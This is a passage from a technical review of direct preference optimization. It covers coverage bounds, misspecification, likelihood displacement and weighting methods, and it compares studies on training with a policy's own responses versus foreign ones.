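In theory, DPO should produce the same policy as reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model. Both aim to maximise

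$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and the second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Both expectations are over responses that the policy itself writes. Reinforcement learning samples such responses and can penalise them. DPO compares only the responses in its data.

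Song and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses. Suppose the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and that A and B are equally good. The best policy is then the reference model itself. But a policy that writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time has the same DPO loss, because A and B are still equally likely. So does a policy that writes A and B 5% of the time each and C 90% of the time. No preference pair contains C, so the DPO loss doesn't penalize writing it, however bad it is. Both policies have infinite KL divergence from the reference model, because they sometimes write C and the reference model never does.

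Coverage is the condition that rules this out. A reference model that supplies the training responses covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

Global coverage requires this for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee. If global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ and the implicit rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model, then DPO's shortfall from the best achievable $J$ is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model, the bound has the same form but uses the smaller local constant, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference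 model.

DPO's guarantee is almost uninformative for language models. These models give every response some probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite, but it must be at least one divided by the probability of the least likely response. A log-probability of −200, which is ordinary for a few paragraphs of text, makes it at least about $10^{87}$. The local constant can also be very large, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is more useful for identifying where DPO can fail than for predicting how badly it will do.

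The paper proposes a remedy called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). The policy trains on the existing pairs with DPO and also generates fresh, unlabelled responses, which are used to estimate and penalise its KL divergence from the reference model. Compared with DPO alone, this lowered the divergence from 69 to 49 on a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries from 44.4% to 50.5%. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into text that no pair covers, but it adds no information about which fresh responses are good. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning.

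### Perfect labels that lead to a worse policy

The DPO derivation also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters produces the ideal policy. If none does, DPO is misspecified, meaning that the model being fitted cannot match the process behind the data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the policy DPO learns then depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data, even with unlimited pairs and labels that follow the true rewards.

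They prove that DPO picks the implicit reward function $r$, out of those the policy can express, that minimizes

$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big).$$

Here $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ in the data, $p^*$ is the true probability that a rater prefers $y$, $p_r$ is the probability implied by $r$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures the gap between these two probabilities. If the policy can match every true preference, the sum reaches zero whatever the counts. Otherwise, DPO fits the rare comparisons less well in order to fit the common ones better.

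In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so B is the best. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Any change to $\theta$ that makes A more likely makes B less likely.

A's reward is one unit higher than C's. If nearly all the data compare A with C, DPO matches that difference by raising $\theta$, which lowers the probability of B. The table gives the result for $\beta = 2$.

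| Comparisons in the data | Probability of B after DPO | Average reward after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost only A with C | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.41 | 2.08 |
| Almost only A with B | 0.42 | 2.09 |

In the first row, the policy gets worse even though every label is fair. By the formula, training goes in the wrong direction once comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other comparisons. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ and raise the average reward, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on.

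Coverage is perfect here because the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The example does not contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that DPO's implicit rewards are accurate on the data. A policy with one parameter cannot make them accurate for all three responses.

The choice of generator controls how many comparisons involve each response. A generator that rarely writes B will produce few comparisons involving it, and labelling the pairs more carefully won't add any. Even a very large model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so some misspecification is certain, but a one-parameter example can't show how much this matters in practice.

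Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each training response an adjustable offset to its implicit reward. The offsets account for differences in reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty restricts them to changes that would leave the best reachable policy the same. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. The gain is surprisingly large for preference data that don't teach the subjects of the test. The result needs replication, and it doesn't establish that misspecification held DPO back.

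### Why the chosen response can lose probability

In the four-answer example, the chosen answer cannot become less likely. Its log-probability changes by $1 - \log Z$. Since $Z$ is an average of $e$, $1/e$ and 1, weighted by the old probabilities, it cannot exceed $e$, so the change cannot be negative. Likelihood displacement must therefore come from something the example leaves out.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trace it to the model's internal representations. Before predicting each token, a language model turns the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

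Take the simplest case, one prompt with a single token as each response. A small DPO step adds a multiple of $h$ to $W_{y^+}$ and subtracts the same multiple from $W_{y^-}$. It also moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. Adding up the effects on the chosen token, its log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\big(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)\big)\,\lVert h\rVert^2 \;+\; \big\langle W_{y^+} - \overline{W},\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\big\rangle,$$

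where $\overline{W} = \sum_z \pi(z)\,W_z$ is the average unembedding, weighted by probability. This is a more compact form of Razin and colleagues' result.

The first term comes from changing the unembeddings and is never negative. It corresponds to the four-answer example, in which each logit moves separately. If the hidden embedding stayed fixed, there would be no displacement. The second term comes from moving the embedding, which changes every token's logit at once. It is negative if the direction from the rejected token's unembedding to the chosen token's has a larger dot product with the average unembedding than with the chosen token's.

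This is more likely when the chosen and rejected tokens are similar. Most of what they share cancels in $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, and the small difference that remains may have little to do with what the chosen token means. Suppose that unembeddings are single numbers on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and that $h$ starts at zero, so all three are equally likely. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases $h$, because −1 is higher than −2. If the unembeddings stay fixed and $h$ reaches 1, "No" is more likely than "Never", as intended (0.11 against 0.04), but "Yes" has a probability of 0.84.

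Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They trained three models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then applied DPO to a single prompt with one-token responses. When "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. When "Sure" was preferred to "Yes", Llama-3-8B's probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. Displacement can also be harmless. When the same model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

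With only one prompt and one-token responses, the cause can't be conflicting examples or long responses. Adding more prompts can make the problem worse because they also change the shared unembeddings.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

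$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

The exact formula multiplies each inner product between two embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Most of these coefficients were positive in practice, so the score sets them all to one. A high score means that the model's embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses are very similar, and it predicts more displacement.

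To test this, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking and trained on each set separately. The chosen responses lost more probability in the sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring set. Ranking pairs by how many edits would turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. A pair can therefore cause displacement even if its two answers are worded differently, and a constructed negative that differs by one word may be harmless. The score also depends on length, because a longer rejected response adds more inner products, nearly all of them positive. The team provides a length-normalized version for selecting data.

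Sampling both responses from the policy does not prevent displacement and can make it more likely, because two samples often say nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues observed a harmful case with refusals that the policy had written itself. The responses in a pair should be similar to what the policy writes, but not too similar to each other. These aims conflict most when the policy is confident and gives nearly the same answer every time.

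The theory assumes that training can set each hidden embedding freely, but the layers of a real model link them. It also predicts how fast the chosen response loses probability much better than it predicts where that probability goes. Razin and colleagues leave open where it goes for long responses, although this determines whether displacement does any harm.

### Weighting pairs by how likely the policy is to write them

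A developer who already has a dataset of foreign pairs can give less weight to those that the policy would be unlikely to write. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derive such a method, weighted preference optimization, from a thought experiment that repeatedly samples two responses from the policy and keeps them only if they match a labelled pair in the dataset. Each pair would turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, so multiplying its loss by this product imitates training on the policy's own samples.

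In the four-answer example, the own pair would get a weight of 0.228, the foreign good answer over the own bad one 0.0038 and the foreign pair 0.0001. For full-length responses the differences would be astronomically larger, and a few pairs would receive all the weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore average over tokens and adjust for how certain the policy is at each position. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the policy gives to the $t$-th of a response's $n$ tokens, and let $q_t$ be the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary at that position. The weight of a response and the loss are then

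$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t}{q_t}\right)^{1/n},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y^+)\,w(x,y^-)\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

The divisor $q_t$ is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position, so a token with a probability of 10% can be typical at one position and unusual at another. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, each has a ratio of 1, which counts as typical. If it gives one token 90% and another 10%, the second has a ratio of only 0.12.

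Zhou and colleagues compared the two losses on UltraFeedback's existing pairs and on a mixed dataset built from five responses by the starting model and one by GPT-4-turbo for each prompt. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, averaged over five runs.

| Starting model and data | DPO (%) | WPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT, UltraFeedback pairs | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback pairs | 28.2 | 33.8 |
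| Mistral-7B after SFT, mixed data | 37.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mixed data | 44.2 | 45.8 |

If WPO's weights work by reducing mismatch, they should help less when much of the data comes from the policy. They did for Llama but not for Mistral. The adjustment for certainty accounted for more than half of the gain on Mistral's UltraFeedback pairs, where WPO scored only 22.0 without it.

Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, while using only the chosen response was usually worse than plain DPO. This fits the idea that a pair is most useful when it discourages a response the policy would write, and that the chosen response can come from another source.

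The chat gains came with weaker performance in mathematics. On GSM8K, Llama trained on the mixed data scored 75.1 with DPO and 66.7 with WPO. In a later test by another team, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval when trained with WPO on a similar mixture, compared with 48.1 when trained with plain DPO on its own samples.

WPO can only reweight existing pairs, so if the policy makes a mistake that no rejected response contains, WPO has no relevant pair to upweight. It also gives the least weight to responses the policy is unlikely to produce, including those that would teach it something new, and it doesn't help when the two responses in a pair are too similar. Zhou and colleagues say that a gap between off-policy and on-policy data remains.

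A different weakness affects pairs that prefer a foreign answer to one of the policy's own. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.38, its log-probability for the chosen answer is 3.6 lower. DPO's push therefore weakens before the policy prefers the chosen answer, as in the example from Yuan and colleagues. Their solution is to ignore the reference model's preference whenever it favours the rejected answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight would then fall from 0.59 to 0.50, instead of from 0.50 to 0.41, by the time the policy finds the two answers equally likely. This keeps the push going for longer but does not make the foreign answer easier for the policy to learn.

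### Letting a stronger model begin the answer

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the responses instead of the weights. A stronger model writes the first few tokens, and the policy continues from there. The opening often determines what kind of answer follows. In one example, the policy was prompted for a specific event and declined to give one. When the stronger model supplied the opening "A few years ago", the policy described an event in detail.

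The team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write the openings and a reward model to score five responses per prompt, then paired the best with the worst. They also tried having the policy rewrite the stronger model's complete answer in its own words. For each source, they recorded the average reward to measure quality and the WPO weight $w(x,y)$ to measure how close the responses were to the policy's own. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B-it trained with plain DPO.

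| Source of the responses | Average reward | Average weight | Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
| The stronger model | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |
| Stronger model's opening, policy's continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |
| Policy's rewrite of the stronger model's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 |

The shared answers were nearly as good as the stronger model's and nearly as likely under the policy as its own. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method scored 50.6, compared with 48.1 for the policy's own samples. Openings of two to ten tokens worked best. Longer openings added little reward and made the text less likely under the policy, and beyond 50 tokens the reward began to fall.

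The table makes the trade-off look better than it is. The policy wrote its continuations at a temperature of 0.6 but its ordinary samples at 0.8, and a lower temperature favours likely tokens. When both were sampled at 0.8, the weight of the continuations was 0.86. The weight is an average over tokens, so a short opening that the policy didn't write barely changes it. If four tokens in a 300-token answer are each a hundred times less likely than usual, the whole answer is a hundred million times less likely, but the weight drops by only 6%. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their own method but used settings from earlier work for on-policy training, so part of the gain of 2.5 to 3.5 points may come from tuning.

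An opening also can't supply knowledge that the policy lacks. If the policy hasn't learned the right dilution of bleach, four tokens from a stronger model will rarely provide it, and the response will start better but contain the same mistake. The method also needs a reward model that scores the finished responses reliably, and it does nothing to keep the two responses in a pair different from each other. If an opening can turn an unnecessary refusal into an answer, it might also turn a justified refusal into one. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and they name the lack of safety data as a limitation.

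## Experiments comparing own and foreign responses

If distribution mismatch matters in practice, a policy should learn more from its own responses than from foreign ones. Most early results fit this prediction, but many of the experiments changed the training algorithm along with the source of the responses. In later experiments that kept the algorithm fixed, whether the policy's own responses worked better depended on the policy and on the foreign responses.

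### The case for on-policy data in 2024

In early 2024, researchers disagreed about whether DPO on a fixed dataset could replace reinforcement learning. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared methods of both kinds on small artificial problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale training with the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback preference datasets. They grouped the methods mainly by whether each one samples new responses from the policy and whether it has a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of some responses.

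| | Negative gradient | No negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the policy | PPO, REINFORCE | SFT on the policy's highest-scoring samples |
| Fixed responses only | DPO, IPO | SFT on the chosen responses |

PPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning algorithms, and IPO is closely related to DPO. Methods that sampled from the policy or used a negative gradient generally did better than SFT on fixed responses, and combining the two improved results further.

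Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to how fast each method moves probability. SFT trains the policy to make every good response in the data more likely, which they call mode-covering. The other methods are mode-seeking, meaning they quickly concentrate probability on some of the good responses. In the four-answer example from the previous section, an SFT step on the policy's own good answer would lower the probability of its bad answer from 0.38 to 0.22, while a DPO step with the same scaling would lower it to 0.08 because of the negative gradient.

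Sampling from the policy helped when the reference model rarely gave high-reward responses, because the policy could move towards them gradually, with each batch of samples coming from a slightly better policy than the last. If the reference model already gave such responses often, SFT on fixed data could be enough.

It is puzzling that sampling helps at all in these experiments. A reward model labels the new samples, but it learned from the same fixed pairs that DPO uses, so the samples add no new information about what people prefer. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated this by training policies with the same loss on two sources of responses. They used IPO, which minimizes

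$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - m\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is a fixed target for the margin. In offline training, both responses came from a public dataset. In online training, the current policy wrote both, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better one.

The team measured how often a separate preference model rated the policy's responses above those of a fixed baseline. They plotted this against the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model to compare policies that had moved equally far from it. On all four tasks (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), performance first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, because the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. Online training generally did better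 than offline training at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. The gap between the peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two tasks.

Better tuning cannot explain the advantage of online training, since the team tried only one setting for it and many for offline training. Computation might explain part of the advantage, because KL divergence doesn't measure the computation needed to generate and label new responses.

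Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

- The online responses cover a wider range of text. Differences in coverage did not convincingly explain the gap.
- The responses in the fixed dataset are too poor. Differences in their quality did not convincingly explain it either.
- Offline training produces policies that are worse at telling good responses from bad ones. The opposite was true: these policies ranked pairs more accurately but wrote worse responses.
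- The gap comes from using a loss that compares two responses. It remained with a loss that does not.
- Larger policies would close the gap. It remained as the policies grew.

Generating the dataset from a distribution close to the SFT model's own did improve offline training. This imitates the start of online training and is the study's best evidence that the source of the responses itself matters.

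*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) criticizes DPO with an example much like Song and colleagues' counterexample about coverage. In the paper's example, DPO can produce a policy that gives a response 90% of the time although the reference model never gives it, while PPO's penalty rules this out. According to Pan and colleagues, the paper's experiments also showed that a mismatch between the training data and the base model hurts DPO more than PPO.

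Comparing PPO with DPO cannot isolate the effect of where the responses come from, because PPO also adds a reward model and an explicit penalty on the policy's own samples. Tang and colleagues' experiment isolates this effect better, but their online policies still kept receiving new responses while the offline ones reused a fixed set.

### The same data for five different models

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared own and foreign responses using the same prompts and training method (DPO). Each foreign pair contained the UltraFeedback response that GPT-4 had rated highest and one of the other three, chosen at random. Each pair of own responses contained two samples from the policy. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs, replacing GPT-4's labels on the foreign ones.

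Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training. Zephyr-7B was a Mistral model that had only been through SFT, and the team ran one pass of SFT on Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. After one round of DPO, they trained each model for a second round on pairs of either its own or foreign responses. For the pairs of own responses, they drew new samples from the current weights. The table shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval.

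| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Foreign | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Own | Foreign | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Foreign | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
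| Foreign | Foreign | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own samples as from the foreign responses, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own samples as from the foreign ones. In the second round, Llama still did better with its own samples, whichever source it had started with. Zephyr did better with its own samples only if it had first trained on foreign responses, and this order gave by far its best result, 33.3.

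The three weaker models learned little from either source. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate of 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points, so Phi-2's changes in the first round could be chance. But foreign responses did better than the models' own samples in all nine comparisons among these models, which would be unlikely if the source made no difference.

This seems to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found sampling most useful when good responses are rare under the policy, and they are rarest under a weak one. The amount of sampling could explain the difference. Sun and colleagues drew two responses per prompt before each round and none during it. A weak policy is unlikely to produce a good response in two attempts, and the training run ends before the policy can build on any improvement.

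### Two stages or relative strength?

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about what raters prefer and improves most with diverse responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it has learned these preferences and benefits more from high-quality responses. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on foreign responses, and the other three models stayed in the first.

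They also propose an algorithm for deciding which stage a model is in:

1. Sample two responses from the policy to each prompt, and take the two responses to the same prompt from the dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's responses with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. Count the wins. If the dataset's responses win more often, train on the dataset. Otherwise, train on the policy's samples.

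The team used 2,000 prompts, which they estimate cost 3.2% as much as one pass of DPO training. The policy's responses won 62% of the comparisons for Llama at the start, 40% for Zephyr and between 22% and 35% for the other models. After a round on foreign responses, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. (The paper describes these scores as the dataset's share of wins, but this contradicts the algorithm, and the results fit only if they are the policy's share.)

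The theory behind the algorithm imagines an ideal distribution of responses, $\pi_G$, whose log-probabilities reproduce the true preferences:

$$P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

The better source is then the one whose probabilities rank responses more like $\pi_G$ does. The team assumes that each source gives higher probability to its own responses than to the other's. They checked this for the policies, which favored their own responses in 84% to 97% of comparisons. If the assumption holds, a source agrees with the true preferences exactly when its own response wins, so the team can identify the better source by counting wins.

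Counting wins picked the better source in 14 of the 15 comparisons in the table. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. Its responses won 58% of the time, but foreign responses still helped more in the next round. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's samples, which won only 46% of comparisons in another test. That test, judged by GPT-4-turbo, compared the samples only with the dataset's chosen responses, which made it harder to win. This explanation may be right, but it also means that the algorithm's answer can change with the judge and the responses compared.

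The results also fit a simpler account, in which a policy learns more from its own samples if they are better than the foreign responses. The algorithm measures which responses are better, and this account doesn't require stages. Zephyr was the only one of the five models to switch stages, and its responses had improved greatly by then, so the simpler account would predict the switch too. A stronger test of the stages would train the weak models until they also switched.

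However, relative strength doesn't explain everything. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs of responses sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again labelled by PairRM. Llama's responses won 58.8% of comparisons with the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, so they were better on average.

| Source of the responses | Zephyr after one round | Zephyr after a first round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
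| UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| Zephyr itself | 13.7 | 33.3 |

In the first round, Llama's responses helped no more than Zephyr's own, although they were foreign and of high quality. In both datasets, a single model wrote both responses in each pair. This result supports the idea that a weak policy first needs pairs with more contrast, and it shows that UltraFeedback's advantage did not come simply from using foreign responses.

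The team describes the contrast as diversity and measures it by the average difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. This isn't a good measure of diversity, because positive and negative differences cancel out and the average also reflects how well the policy has learned the ranking. UltraFeedback pairs may instead work better because their responses differ more in quality, or because PairRM labels such pairs more reliably. GPT-4 also still influences the data after the relabelling, since every pair includes the response it rated highest.

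UltraFeedback was at a disadvantage in the second round because it supplies only one pair per prompt. The team used all the prompts, so the policy apparently trained on the same pairs again, while the other two sources provided new responses. This could explain much of the drop in UltraFeedback's benefit from 12.7 points to 3.0. The comparison of Zephyr's own samples with Llama's doesn't have this problem. Zephyr's samples did better by four points after correction for length, but the uncorrected win rates were almost equal, at 36.9% and 37.0%.

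The team repeated the main experiment with SLiC-HF, another objective for training on pairs, and mostly found the same pattern. But when Llama trained on foreign responses and then on its own, its score fell from 28.9 to 12.7, although the algorithm had recommended Llama's own samples. DPO produced no such drop, and the team did not establish what caused the drop with SLiC-HF.

The experiments show clearly that the better source of responses depends on the model. They provide some evidence that weak models need more contrast between the responses in a pair, but only one model's results suggest that training has two distinct stages.

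### How much the chosen response matters

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of response quality separately from the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model and used a reward model to score several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. Raising the quality of both responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 or 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. Widening the gap by making the rejected responses worse, with the chosen responses unchanged, added only 0.8 or 1.4 points.

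These changes differed in size when measured by reward. Per point of reward, improving both responses at a constant gap raised AlpacaEval scores by 2.3 to 4.0 points, and widening the gap by worsening the rejected response raised them by 0.3 to 0.9. The chosen response therefore still mattered more, at least once a pair had some gap. The smallest average gap in these experiments was 1.34, so they don't show what happens when two responses are almost equally good.

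The team also derived a case in which the rejected response hardly matters. Suppose that the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones throughout training. Early on, the implicit rewards are small, so every pair has a weight of about one half. The average push from the rejected responses is then zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^- \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

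Adding the next term in the approximation gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

which is SFT on the chosen responses with a small penalty for leaving the reference model. In practice, the two methods did give similar results. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with fresh rejected samples scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

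The cancellation happens only if the rejected response is a random sample from the policy. If the developer picks out the policy's bad answers, the push against them no longer averages to zero, and the pair can correct specific mistakes. The push also doesn't average to zero if a different, weaker model writes the rejected responses, as in delta learning. That explains how Geng and colleagues could improve a policy with DPO on chosen responses that harmed it in SFT.

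The two teams' claims are also more compatible than they seem. Both started from the Tulu 3 SFT model. Pan and colleagues raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8 even when they paired a low-quality chosen response with the worst response, so weak chosen responses were enough for a large improvement. Replacing the low-quality chosen responses with the best ones raised the chat score further, and also raised MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.4 to 64.8 and GSM8K from 79.3 to 80.4.

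Weak chosen responses worked less well on Open Assistant 2. Training on pairs in which a low-quality response was chosen over the worst one raised the AlpacaEval score by only 2.5 points and lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, from 74.3 to 66.5. Even with the best chosen responses, the IFEval score stayed below its starting value. These failures are consistent with the delta learning hypothesis.

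### Adding a few of the policy's own samples

Pan and colleagues then replaced 10% or 20% of the pairs in a foreign dataset. For each selected prompt, the SFT model generated eight responses, and the team kept the one the reward model scored highest. According to the paper's appendix, they compared this response with the dataset's chosen one and made the higher-scoring one the new chosen response and the other the rejected one. Each new pair therefore contained one of the model's own responses and one foreign response.

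| Average reward of the dataset's chosen responses | Pairs replaced | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | None | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

When the chosen responses were good, replacing about 4,000 pairs added nearly five points on AlpacaEval, and replacing twice as many gave no further gain. The change also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

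Mixing gave a small gain when the chosen responses were poorer. Pan and colleagues report a gain of 1.9 points, from 25.8 to 27.7, but the unmixed dataset that scored 25.8 had chosen responses averaging −4.90, which didn't match the mixed data's average. The unmixed dataset that did match scored 26.7, which would reduce the gain to 1.0 point. The benefit was probably smaller because the policy can't learn from a poor foreign answer how to improve on its own best sample.

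This experiment supports using a small number of mixed-generator pairs, but not training on pairs in which both responses come from the policy. The result fits WPO's success when weighting pairs by the rejected response alone. However, the new pairs also replaced easy comparisons with harder ones, because the rejected response was now either the policy's best of eight samples or the response the dataset had originally marked as chosen. The gain could have come from mixing generators or from the harder comparisons.

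### Own samples against better and worse datasets

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) provide a broader comparison in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, although they mainly wanted to test a new training method, QRPO. QRPO trains on individual responses, scoring each by the share of the starting model's samples that it equals or beats. They compared QRPO with DPO and two other methods that use pairs, training 225 models with each method.

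For every method, they tried six data settings. Training began either from the initial model or from a version after SFT on the dataset's chosen responses. The responses came from one of three sources:

- the existing dataset
- the best and worst of six samples from the model at the start of training
- two random samples from that model, ranked by the reward model.

The experiments used two starting models, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and two datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. Magpie-Air contains responses from Llama-8B-Instruct, which was stronger than either starting model. UltraFeedback's responses were worse than the starting models' own. The same reward model, ArmoRM, scored all the responses. The researchers selected the best combination of settings for each method using separate validation prompts.

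Most methods did best with the dataset's responses on Magpie-Air but with the model's own samples on UltraFeedback. Because the starting models were the same, this supports the view that the better source depends on how strong the dataset's responses are relative to the model's own. SFT on the chosen responses gives further evidence that the datasets differ in quality, since it raised the Tulu model's AlpacaEval score from 18.1 to 23.0 on Magpie-Air but lowered it to 9.8 on UltraFeedback.

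The better source also depended on the penalty strength $\beta$. When the team trained the Tulu model on Magpie-Air with QRPO, the model's own samples worked better at $\beta = 0.1$, but the dataset's responses worked better at $\beta = 0.003$ and gave the best result overall. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to text it already writes, so it can make little use of foreign responses, while a weak penalty lets it imitate them more closely. Matrenok and colleagues warn that training with such a weak penalty may be unstable in large pipelines that teach many skills at once.

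### Why the studies disagree

The table compares these studies with two from earlier sections. Starting strength is the length-corrected AlpacaEval score before training, where available. These scores can be compared only within a study, since the Tulu 3 SFT model scored 12.7 in one study and 18.1 in another.

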